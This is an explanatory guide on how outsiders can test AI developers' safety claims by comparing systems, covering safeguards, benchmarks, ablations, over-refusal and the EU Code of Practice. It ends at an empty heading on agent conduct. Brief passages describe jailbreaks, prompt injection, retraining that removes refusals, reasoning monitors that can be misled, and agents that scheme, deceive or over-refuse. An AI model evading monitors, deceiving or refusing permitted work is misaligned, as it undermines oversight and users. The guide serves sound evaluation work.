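# How to check an AI developer's safety claims by independent comparison with other systems

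## Safety architectures, safety claims and outside checks

An AI model is a neural network that a developer trains on large amounts of data until it can produce useful text, images, computer code or actions. The product people use combines the model with software that passes requests in and answers out. In many newer products, this software also lets the model search the web, run programs or operate other services. These systems can do harm, for example by helping a criminal, giving dangerous medical advice or deleting files that their user needed. Developers therefore add safeguards and tell customers, regulators and the public that these safeguards make the system safe.

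A safety claim is a statement that a named system avoids a named harm to a stated degree under stated conditions. Many public statements leave out some of these details. "Safe by design", for instance, omits both the harm and the degree. Developers often support their claims with a comparison in which their own system outperforms its rivals. Since they choose the rivals and the tests themselves, a buyer or regulator may want a third party to run the same tests on the developer's system and on other systems (the comparators) to see whether the difference holds.

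Developers publish little evidence that outsiders can use to check safety claims. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 AI agents, which are systems that can take actions to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of them, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers also vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review from February 2026.

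### Kinds of safety architecture

A safety architecture is the combination of training, filters, permissions, monitoring and rules that a developer says makes its system safe. The phrase has no settled technical meaning. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses a similar term, "safeguard architectures", for protections that AI companies spread across the model, the application and the monitoring of its use. One of the paper's examples is OpenAI's account of GPT-4, which describes combining changes to the model with system-level controls, monitoring and outside evaluation. OpenAI conceded in the same account that its safeguards remained brittle against some attacks.

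Trained behaviour comes from the model itself, with no other program involved. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, including refusals, or has people compare answers and adjusts the model towards those they prefer. If a user asks how to build a pipe bomb, the model declines. However, the dangerous knowledge usually stays in the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, noted in its June 2025 report on safeguards that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the effect. The model may also answer a request it had refused when someone rephrases it or splits it into steps.

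A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into the model or what comes out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a description of both uses by NVIDIA, a chip and software company. An input filter can reject a request or alter it, for instance by masking personal data. One NVIDIA product filters output by blocking harmful video and blurring faces before the user receives the result. A filter can catch an answer that the model should have refused to give. But it takes extra computing, and an attacker who can disguise a request from the model may also be able to disguise it from the filter.

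Limits on an agent's actions can hold even when the model behaves badly. A developer might run a coding agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet connection and access to a single folder, and require a person to approve each program before the agent runs it. The agent then cannot do jobs that need the internet or files in other folders, which is perhaps one reason why sandboxing isn't universal. Only 9 of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* have documented sandboxing or similar isolation.

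Monitoring means watching the system in use and stepping in when something looks wrong. For example, a program can read an agent's written reasoning while the agent works and alert staff if it finds a plan to erase records. Monitoring can also cover a user's whole history, so it may catch a dangerous question that the user has split into thirty harmless-looking ones. It is imperfect, especially against people who try to evade it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that if developers train a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, that reasoning can become misleading, and a monitor that reads it loses its value.

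A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated condition for every input in a stated range. For a small network that steers a vehicle, an engineer might prove that the steering command never exceeds a fixed angle. Unlike sampling, such a proof covers cases that nobody tested. According to the same review, however, these proofs assume that the conditions of use match those of the test, researchers have not tried them against many types of attacker, and the methods do not yet scale to large models. A developer who calls a chatbot's safety "guaranteed" is therefore probably referring to some smaller component, such as the code that checks permissions, or using the word loosely.

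Most developers combine several of these safeguards, which engineers call defence-in-depth. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* illustrates this with slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice may cover the holes in another. How much the extra layers help depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose that three layers each miss one attack in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but if the same disguise defeats every layer, one in ten gets through. The second and third layers then add nothing, although a diagram of the design would look the same in both cases.

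### Claims about design, behaviour and outcome

It matters whether a developer's claim is about design, behaviour or outcomes. "The system has three layers" is about design. "It refuses requests for phishing emails" (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords) is about behaviour, and "It prevents phishing" is about outcomes.

An outsider can check a design claim by reading the code and settings or by interviewing the engineers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming that a specific claim or property is true, and evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or an organisation. Design claims mostly need verification, usually with access to information that the developer does not publish. Putting the same requests to several systems does not settle design claims, because a system with one good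 layer may give the same answers as a system with three. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between refusals that come from the model's own training and refusals that an external filter imposes, but the user may receive the same message in both cases.

A comparison measures behaviour most directly, because the evaluator sends the same requests to each system and counts the failures. Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies relevant to safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use), describe a shift towards this kind of evidence. The reason is that large AI models aren't built to a detailed specification, and their developers discover much of what the models can do only by testing them after training. Aircraft control software does follow such a specification, so its engineers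 can argue for safety largely from the design.

Outcome claims are harder to check because the amount of harm depends on what people do with the answers and what they could have found elsewhere. A comparison can still test these claims if it measures the harm itself or a safe stand-in for it. For example, an evaluator might give one group of volunteers the developer's system, a second group a rival system and a third group only a search engine, then count how many people in each group complete a mock version of the harmful task.

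A system can pass a test of its behaviour and still allow a harmful outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of hot-wiring a car. A user asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch of an older car, and in another which of its wires need to touch. A model that refuses every explicit request for help with stealing a car may still answer both questions, which together give the user the instructions.

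### The vocabulary of a safety test

To test the claim that a customer-service chatbot refuses to help with phishing, an evaluator needs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The benchmark might contain 200 requests for fraudulent emails and count every usable email as a failure. The judge is the person, program or AI model that decides whether an answer counts as a failure. For example, a second model might read each reply and mark it "usable" or "not usable". A refusal is a reply that declines the request, such as the chatbot saying it cannot help impersonate a bank. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, such as a bank employee's request for a leaflet warning customers about phishing.

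The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals that testers got a system to fulfil, as decided by the judge. If testers try to get 50 different fraudulent emails and the judge counts 6 as usable, the rate is 12 percent. The rate depends on the rules of the attack, including how many attempts are allowed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* charts developers' own figures for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the system reads, such as a web page. Those figures allow ten attempts. With only one attempt, the same systems' rates would be no higher, and probably much lower.

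A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up tasks or runs it in several steps. A scaffold for the phishing test might let the model look up a target's employer, draft an email and then revise it. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations prompted models the way a person asks a chatbot a question. Such a test may miss what the same model can do with tools and repeated tries.

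### Who does the testing

Developers routinely test their own systems. They know these systems best and have full access to them, but they also want to release them. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which internal safety teams face pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a product can launch on time.

A contractor who tests a developer's system from outside still works for the developer. OpenAI stated in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers payment to all its third-party assessors, that some decline it, and that no payment depends on the result. OpenAI also reviews and approves what they publish. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company set out further principles for outside assessors in September 2026, including time to fix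 problems before findings are published.

A rival developer may have resources that few contractors can match. OpenAI said it had not asked outsiders to repeat certain worst-case experiments because the infrastructure and expertise are not commonly available outside the major AI labs. Another major lab would have both, but it would also gain from a bad result for its competitor, so readers have reason to treat its adverse findings as cautiously as the developer's own favourable ones.

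An independent body has no commercial stake in the outcome. Government institutes are the clearest examples. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety issues that developers then addressed before release. "External evaluator" is a broader term for any tester outside the developer, including one that the developer pays or grants access, so an external evaluator is not necessarily independent. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators, while questions remained about the state of the science and the independence of the field.

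### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

Outside assessors also differ in their purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's technical report *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) divides their work into three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The forum drew mainly on its member companies' practices and presented them as current practice because no agreed standards existed.

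In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own testing by rerunning the tests, reviewing the method, or examining the reasoning from the results to the conclusion. A reviewer of the method might ask whether a set of hacking exercises measures the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles. OpenAI used confirmation for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Its staff had retrained the model for harmful uses to estimate the worst an attacker could achieve. Outside assessors reviewed the procedure over several weeks, and OpenAI changed it in response. However, a review of the method cannot catch mistakes in running the tests. Repeating the tests exactly requires a near-identical version of the model and the original prompts and scoring rules, which assessors often struggle to get.

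In robustness work, the assessor uses different methods from the developer's, including deliberate attacks. The Frontier Model Forum names METR, which uses its own tasks to measure how well models carry out AI research autonomously, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is scheming (pursuing hidden aims). Confidence grows when several parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one because the result depends heavily on the testers' skill, and even experts can miss a method that somebody discovers after release.

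Supplementation adds outside expertise or staff to the developer's own testing. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test that the company's engineers could not. The forum describes such work as more about extending what the developer can do than about evaluating safety claims. An announcement that a company "worked with outside experts" may refer only to supplementation, so it doesn't establish that anyone outside the company checked the claim.

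An evaluator can rerun the developer's comparison with the same rival systems and settings to confirm it, or choose new tests to probe its robustness. The developer's lead might disappear on the new tests even if the rerun reproduces the published figures exactly.

### Four questions for a comparison

A low failure rate does not by itself show that a safety architecture works, since the model may be too weak to do the harm in question, or the test requests may be so crude that any system would refuse them. An ablation, which tests the same system with one part removed, helps to show what that part contributes. OpenAI has given outside cybersecurity and biosafety testers versions of its models with and without safeguards, which allows this kind of comparison. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards together as well as individually, because safeguards that work on their own can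 still leave gaps when combined.

Lee and colleagues found that comparative safety arguments frequently rest on a baseline whose own safety the writers never establish. Showing that a system is "no worse than the previous version" provides little assurance if nobody assessed the previous version. The choice of baseline can also have regulatory consequences. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to reduce risks, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

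A comparison that counts only harmful answers will tend to favour the most restrictive product. A chatbot that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, but it is useless. Real systems are less extreme, but when developers tune detection systems to catch nearly every harmful request, those systems often reject harmless requests too and slow the service down.

Finally, a result should be reported with the conditions under which it holds. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says an assessment should disclose the system tested, its tools and test software, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available to it and the checks on the results. The test date should be disclosed too. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers may update a model without telling the businesses that build on it, so a score from March can describe a system that is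 no longer in use by June.

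## Stating the claim and choosing what to compare it with

Suppose the developer of the customer-service chatbot announces, "Our architecture is safer than the leading models." An evaluator cannot test this claim because it doesn't specify the chatbot's version, the harm or the rival models. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a template that helps make the claim specific, in which a measurement gives the amount of a concept in a population of instances. For the chatbot, each instance could be one conversation, and the population could be all conversations in which a member of the public asks for a phishing email. The concept is compliance with the request, and the amount is the percentage of conversations that end with a usable email.

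A safety claim also needs a threshold, and a comparative claim needs a named rival and a margin. The announcement might become:

> On its standard settings, version 4.2 of the chatbot writes a usable phishing email in at most 2 percent of English conversations in which a person without technical training asks for one up to five times. Its rate is at least 3 percentage points below that of version 7 of the named rival under the same conditions.

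Either sentence can be false while the other is true. If the chatbot's rate is 2 percent and the rival's is 3, the chatbot meets the threshold but doesn't beat the rival by the claimed margin. If the rates are 5 and 12 percent, it beats the rival by that margin, but its own rate is too high to meet the threshold.

The version number is there because the same model can have several versions with different tools or safeguards. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), an EU document that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, therefore uses "model" to mean a single version wherever it compares models.

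The kind of user determines how hard the evaluator should try to make the system fail. OpenAI separates claims that one system outperforms another from claims that a system's safeguards withstand attack. For a controlled comparison, it recommends giving every system the same tasks, scoring and budget. For a claim about safeguards, it recommends testing with the strongest credible attack that the relevant kind of opponent could mount within a stated budget. The chatbot might perform better than its rival when both are tested by an untrained member of the public, yet fail within minutes against a professional fraudster.

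The developer may object that it meant much more than phishing. It can then list the other harms, with a threshold for each. The chatbot may turn out to be better than its rival on fraud and worse on medical advice. There is no obvious way to weigh one against the other, so there may be no single answer to which system is safer overall.

### Four levels from idea to score

Even "usable phishing email" needs a definition before anyone can count such emails. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured disputed ideas such as democracy or media bias. The framework has four levels, shown here for the chatbot.

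| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything that people may understand by a term | "Safe", which could cover fraud, insults, bad medical advice or leaked personal data |
| Systematised concept | An explicit definition, tied to things that people can observe | The reply imitates a real organisation and asks the reader for a password or a payment |
| Measurement instrument | The materials and procedures for measuring | 400 requests, written guidelines for the judge and a rule for adding up the results |
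| Measurement | The score | 8 usable emails in 400 conversations, or 2 percent |

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. They first choose which groups to cover, such as women or people with disabilities. They then look in existing research for language patterns that mark such text, such as comparing a group to an animal, and define the score as the number of times these patterns occur. They decide who should do the counting only after they have defined the score. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups have experience that others lack, and crowdworkers are cheaper but may need more training.

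This order separates disputes about the definition from disputes about the instrument. A bank's fraud investigator can decide whether an email counts as phishing if it contains no link and only asks the reader to ring a number, without knowing anything about machine learning. Whether the judge then applies the definition correctly is a technical matter. If an evaluator writes test items for "safe" without first defining it, the definition is only implicit in the items and the scoring code, where the investigator is unlikely to find it.

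Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often skip the second level. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of whether language models repeat stereotypes. Both tests relied on crowdworkers but didn't give them a precise definition of a stereotype, so workers could disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. The same problem affects comparisons between systems, because two developers can each publish a score for "fraud safety" but have measured different things.

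Running one test on both systems does not fully solve this. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. The two scores need to estimate the same quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. For example, a scoring program that recognises a refusal only by the words "I can't help with that" would apply the same rule to both systems, but it would count a rival's "Sorry, that would be fraud" as a failure to refuse.

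### Broader claims need stronger evidence

The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the stronger the evidence for it has to be. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That result is reasonable evidence that the system can also solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, which also takes common sense and adaptability.

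The paper distinguishes a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, from a construct, which is abstract and needs indirect evidence. "It wrote 8 usable emails in response to these 400 requests" concerns a criterion, and the test log is enough to support it. To say that the rate holds for phishing requests from the public, the developer also needs to show that the 400 requests resemble real ones. A claim about fraud in general would need further tests, such as ones on fake invoices and romance scams. "The chatbot is safe" concerns a construct so broad that no single test could support it.

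A test that fails to support the broad claim may still support a narrower one, and the paper warns against discarding such results. If a phishing test is the only evidence that a system is "safe", an evaluator can still report what the test establishes about phishing. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers on the same research, starts with the question of what exactly someone is claiming.

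### What each comparator isolates

The developer's announcement claims that the chatbot is safer than its rivals and that its architecture is the reason. Testing each claim requires a comparison with different systems. The failure rates below are invented, and the chatbot's rate is 2 percent.

| Comparator | Failure rate | What explains the difference from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the architecture | 40% | All the safeguards together |
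| The same model with a cheap filter | 4% | What the full architecture adds to a simple safeguard |
| The previous version | 5% | Everything that changed between the versions |
| The strongest current rival | 6% | Every difference between two separate products |
| A system that refuses everything | 0% | The chatbot's willingness to answer at all |

Only the first row, an ablation of the whole architecture, shows whether the architecture has any effect. Since the underlying model stays the same, the fall from 40 to 2 percent must come from the safeguards, apart from chance variation. An evaluator can also remove one safeguard at a time, but the results are easy to misread when safeguards overlap. If the filter and the refusal training stop the same requests, removing either one alone may leave the rate at 2 percent and make each look useless, even though removing both would raise it to 40.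 Testing every combination avoids this mistake, but three safeguards already make eight combinations.

The simple filter could be a small off-the-shelf program that blocks messages mentioning passwords or bank logins. In the example, it achieves 36 of the 38 percentage points of improvement. The rest of the architecture halves the remaining failures, from 4 to 2 percent, which may matter a lot if the harm is severe. But a customer who hears that the architecture cut failures by 95 percent would probably also want to know that the filter alone cuts them by 90 percent.

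A comparison with the previous version helps a customer who is deciding whether to upgrade. It provides little evidence about the architecture, because a new version usually has new training data and may be a larger model. The previous version may also have been unsafe.

For a customer choosing between products, the relevant comparison is with the strongest current rival. "Strongest" should mean the current version of the available system that does best on the harm in question. A developer that picks a weaker rival can win easily. Even a fair win doesn't show why one product did better, because the two differ in their models, training data, safeguards and instructions, and any of these could account for the 4 points.

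The system that refuses everything takes a few minutes to build, since it sends the same refusal to every request. If a scoring rule ranks it first, the rule ignores usefulness. The system can also expose the judge's errors, because none of its replies contains a phishing email and any failure the judge records is therefore a mistake.

### Testing before and after safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a research organisation, argue for the first of these comparators in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They define a pre-mitigation model as one with no safeguards, which refuses nothing, and a post-mitigation model as one with safeguards such as refusal training or filters, usually the version the public uses. They want developers to test both, because either test alone can mislead.

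A test without safeguards estimates how much harm someone could do after getting around them, for example by stealing the model or retraining it, but it cannot show whether the safeguards work. A test with safeguards shows how the product responds to the attacks the evaluator tried. Bowen and colleagues treat that result as a lower bound on the possible harm, because attackers keep inventing new methods.

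Whether a model is safe to release depends on both whether it has dangerous abilities and whether it refuses dangerous requests. A model that lacks the abilities and refuses the requests is probably safe to release, even as a download. If it lacks the abilities but answers the requests, it may also be safe for now, but the developer needs better safeguards before building a more capable successor. A model that has the abilities but refuses reliably may be suitable for use through the developer's own servers, provided that nobody can copy or retrain it. If a model has the abilities and answers the requests, the developer should not deploy it without stronger safeguards. An evaluator who tested only for refusal could not tell the first model from the third, since both refuse.

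*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), by the same authors, tested this on four models. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' knowledge from chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone building a chemical weapon. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 percent of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about 50 percent of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15 percent, but answered only 55 and 45 percent of the knowledge questions correctly, respectively. All four models are now old, and the paper calls its risk thresholds arbitrary. The study still shows how three systems with similarly low compliance can carry different risks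 if someone defeats their safeguards.

An outside evaluator will often struggle to run both tests. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed published practice in early 2025, they found that independent evaluators mostly tested the finished product through the developer's servers. The version without safeguards may not exist, because developers can train a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same process. They would then have to build a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer every request it can. Thieves would want such a version, so a developer has some reason to limit access to it.

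A label such as "unprotected" also needs checking. Meta described some of its tests of Llama 3.1 as "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues note that the models tested still refused some requests. If the chatbot's supposedly unprotected version refuses half the phishing requests, a failure rate of 40 percent understates what the model could do, and the architecture will appear to contribute less than it does.

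### Separating safety from capability

A more capable model can score better on a safety test without having better safeguards. Suppose an honesty test asks factual questions and counts false answers as dishonest. A model that knows more facts will score higher, even if it is no more honest.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this problem was. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of tests on which the models differ most. Each model's capabilities score is the weighted sum of its scaled test scores, or (B · PC₁)ᵢ for model *i*, where B is the table of scaled scores and PC₁ is the list of weights. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the chat models' test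 scores.

The next step was to compare the models' capabilities scores with their results on safety tests, where a higher score always meant a safer model. The comparison used Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 100 percent if the order is the same in both, around zero if the rankings are unrelated, and −100 percent if one reverses the other.

| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
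|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 82% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81% |
| MT-Bench (giving answers that people prefer) | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval (treating groups equally in decisions) | 33% |
| Resisting three types of jailbreak (prompts that get round safeguards) | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy (not echoing the user's opinion) | −67% |
| WMDP (lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks) | −81% to −88% |

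For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA looked much like tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability or to the computing power used in training. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains on such benchmarks as safety progress.

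The confound can also make a capable system look less safe. On WMDP, where a model scores well by lacking dangerous knowledge, the weakest models did best. A developer could therefore beat a stronger rival on that test just by having a less capable model.

These results come from older models such as Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, and the correlations may be different for current ones. A property can still be important when the correlation is high, and according to the paper, a low correlation does not show that a test is good. Many of the 26 models also came from the same few families, so they probably provide less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would.

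A score that works well for comparing methods on the same model can be misleading in a comparison with a rival model. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, is the sum of two terms, one for errors in confidence and one that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. When researchers try different methods on the same model, the score may isolate the change in confidence. Across the different language models in the study, however, it had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy, so it mostly reflected which model knew more. A measure of the confidence errors alone had a correlation of 20 percent with accuracy.

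The simplest way to compare at equal capability is to keep the same model and change only the safeguards. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have tended to drift from such rules when a test becomes popular, and they prefer tests that control for capability by design. For a comparison between companies, the evaluator can choose a rival of similar ability in the relevant field. In the later FAR.AI study, GPT-4o and o1 scored similarly on the chemistry questions, so a difference in chemistry knowledge is unlikely to explain why one complied so much more often.

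With more systems, an evaluator can plot failure rates against capability and see whether the developer's product fails less often than others of similar capability. A line fitted to only five or six points will be unreliable.

Matching systems by ability is hard because tests can understate what a system can do. OpenAI points out that refusals can lower a model's score on an ability test, so a heavily safeguarded system may look weaker than it is. Scores also depend on how much text a model is allowed to process and produce. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of cyberattack skills, raising that limit tenfold improved performance by up to 59 percent. If an evaluator sets the limit too low, two systems may appear equal when they are not.

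If versions without safeguards are available, the evaluator can count how many harmful tasks each model can do and how many of those its safeguards prevent. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, system A completes 40 without safeguards and 4 with them, while system B completes 80 and 6. A customer who wants the fewest harmful results should prefer A. But A's lead comes from its weaker model and not from better safeguards, since A's safeguards stopped 36 of 40 tasks (90 percent) and B's stopped 74 of 80 (92.5 percent).

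### Relative and absolute safety

A system can be the safest on the market and still be too dangerous to use. If the chatbot receives 10,000 phishing requests a month, a failure rate of 2 percent means 200 usable emails, and the rival's 6 percent would mean 600. The chatbot is safer than its rival, but whether 200 is acceptable depends on how much damage those emails do. The same number of failures would be much less acceptable if the requests were for help with a biological weapon.

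Developers often leave this threshold vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. An evaluator may therefore have to propose and defend a threshold.

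The same study found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. A developer can argue that its system adds little danger if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. That is reasonable for a single release, at least if the rival's system stays available. As a general rule it is risky, because each company's lapse raises the level of risk that the others may match, and the study warns that standards could weaken collectively as a result. A fixed threshold at least makes any weakening visible.

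The EU's Code of Practice also uses a relative standard, but it limits which models can serve as the reference. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Under that chapter, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" on a particular large-scale risk, such as cyberattacks, if it compares well with a "safe reference model".

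The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets three conditions for the reference model. It must have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or have passed the Code's full risk assessment, with a report sent to the EU's AI Office. The developer must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Under the Code, developers are assumed to know enough about their own models, but about other models only if they have all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training). This will normally rule out a competitor's closed model.

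The new model must then raise no materially different risk scenario. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no difference, such as in abilities or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially. Low scores count in the new model's favour because the rule mainly concerns what a model can do, so a chatbot would not qualify merely by refusing more often than its predecessor.

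This is stricter than "no worse than our rivals", but it has weaknesses. A model that was on sale before July 2025 can become a reference without passing the Code's assessment, so it may be considered acceptable partly because it has no known problems. Minor increases in ability also don't count under the Code if they do not materially raise the risk. These increases could add up if each model became the reference for the next, although the risk of each new reference would also have to be found acceptable. The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information, but the Code gives no figure for it.

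A developer whose model has this status does not have to arrange the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise expects. If the reference model loses its standing, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

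## What the comparison should measure

The sample claim about the chatbot covered only the percentage of conversations that end with a usable phishing email. A bank considering buying the chatbot would also want to know, for instance, whether it turns away customers who have ordinary questions about fraud or takes ten seconds to answer each question. Six criteria cover most of what a buyer or regulator needs to compare.

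| Criterion | What the evaluator counts | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Harmful requests that the system fulfils | Percentage of harmful requests |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that the system refuses | Percentage of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
| Severity | The damage that each failure could do | Number of failures at each level of a written scale |
| Conduct as an agent | Tasks in which the agent cheats, flatters or deceives | Percentage of runs |
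| Usefulness kept | Ordinary work done with the safeguards on and off | Percentage points lost |
| Cost and delay | Money and time that the safeguards add | Extra cost per thousand requests, extra seconds per reply |

A developer can improve its score on any of these measures without improving the product, usually by choosing which items to test or how to count the results.

### Harmful compliance

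The simplest way to lower the measured rate of harmful compliance is to fill the test with requests that every current system refuses. A chatbot will probably refuse to "write a scam email that robs pensioners", but it may write nearly the same email for someone who claims to run staff training.

Obviously harmful requests have one use, which is to check that a system refuses anything at all. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested how 19 models respond to requests for help designing proteins. It included 15 requests that every model ought to refuse, and three models failed to refuse even those.

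How replies are counted matters as much as which requests are sent. Many replies are neither a refusal nor a full answer. On the riskiest requests in *RefusalBench*, nine of 18 frontier models tended to express reservations but still give part of an answer. A developer can lower its reported compliance rate by counting every reply that contains a warning as a refusal. Reporting partial answers as a third category makes this harder.

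### Over-refusal on matched requests

Over-refusal is easy to miss if the harmless requests look nothing like the harmful ones. *TRIDENT* (2025), a safety benchmark for finance, medicine and law, also tests models on 2,000 safe questions in each field, taken from existing question sets. General-purpose models wrongly refused fewer than 1 percent of them. This shows that the models don't refuse everything, but few medical exam questions sound dangerous, so the result is little evidence of whether they would refuse a nurse who asks which dose of a drug is fatal.

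A better test matches each harmful request with a harmless one that resembles it. A test of the bank's chatbot might pair "write an email that gets customers to reveal their passwords" with "is this email asking for my password really from you?" *RefusalBench* has 47 sets of three requests, and within each set the task stays the same while the risk rises. In one set, the requests are for a molecule that binds tightly to a human protein, then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin that the US government restricts. If a model answers the first request and refuses the third, the likely reason is the perceived danger of the target. Across all 141 requests, models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1 percent to 94.6 percent.

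Even among tests built to detect over-refusal, the results vary enormously. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, ran the same models on five of them. The refusal rates for two of the models were:

| Test of harmless requests | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| XSTest | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| PHTest | 25.6% | 5.8% |
| OKTest | 27.0% | 15.7% |
| FalseReject-Test | 58.1% | 31.5% |

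Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 8.5 percent of the harmless requests in XSTest and 58 percent of those in PHTest, so Anthropic could have accurately reported the first figure and a rival the second. The choice of test also changes how the models rank, since Claude refused less often than Llama on XSTest but more than four times as often on PHTest.

Much of the gap comes from how researchers selected the requests. To build their own test, Zhang and colleagues had one AI model write requests that sounded harmful but weren't, and kept a request only if at least one of four other models refused it. People then checked that a safe answer was possible. The 58 percent is therefore a refusal rate on requests that at least one model had already refused, so it doesn't measure how often Claude would refuse an ordinary customer. The most relevant figure for the bank would come from a sample of its own customers'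 messages.

Older tests have the opposite problem of being too easy. XSTest pairs harmless requests with unsafe lookalikes, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page now marks it as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. A developer that reports only XSTest therefore hasn't shown how its model compares with the best ones.

Partial answers complicate this criterion too. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 87.5 percent of their harmless requests. The figure rose to 99.7 percent when they also counted replies that engaged with the request while avoiding anything harmful. Such replies can give the user what they need, but they can also contain nothing useful, and a developer that wanted a low refusal rate could train its model to produce them.

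### The severity of failures

Suppose the judge finds 8 usable phishing emails from the chatbot and 2 from its rival, in 400 requests each. The chatbot's emails are clumsy and would fool few people, but the rival's imitate a real bank so well that the bank's own staff might click on the link. Counting the emails makes the rival look four times as safe because the count doesn't measure how convincing they are.

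To account for the severity of failures, the evaluator can write a scale before testing begins, with a description of each level, and have the judge grade every failure. It is safer to report how many failures fall at each level than to add up the points. If a clumsy email scores 1 and a convincing one scores 4, a system that writes eight clumsy emails ties with one that writes two convincing ones, but only because the evaluator decided that a convincing email is worth four clumsy ones. Reporting the counts lets readers decide how much worse one level is than another.

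Warnings can distort the grades. A judge may consider a reply responsible because it begins with two paragraphs about the dangers of fraud, but a criminal can delete those paragraphs. The judge should therefore grade only the rest of the reply.

The severity of a failure also depends on the model's ability. A more capable model probably writes better phishing emails when it fails, so a small difference in failure rates between a strong model and a weak one may matter less than the difference in what the failures contain.

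### Conduct as an agent

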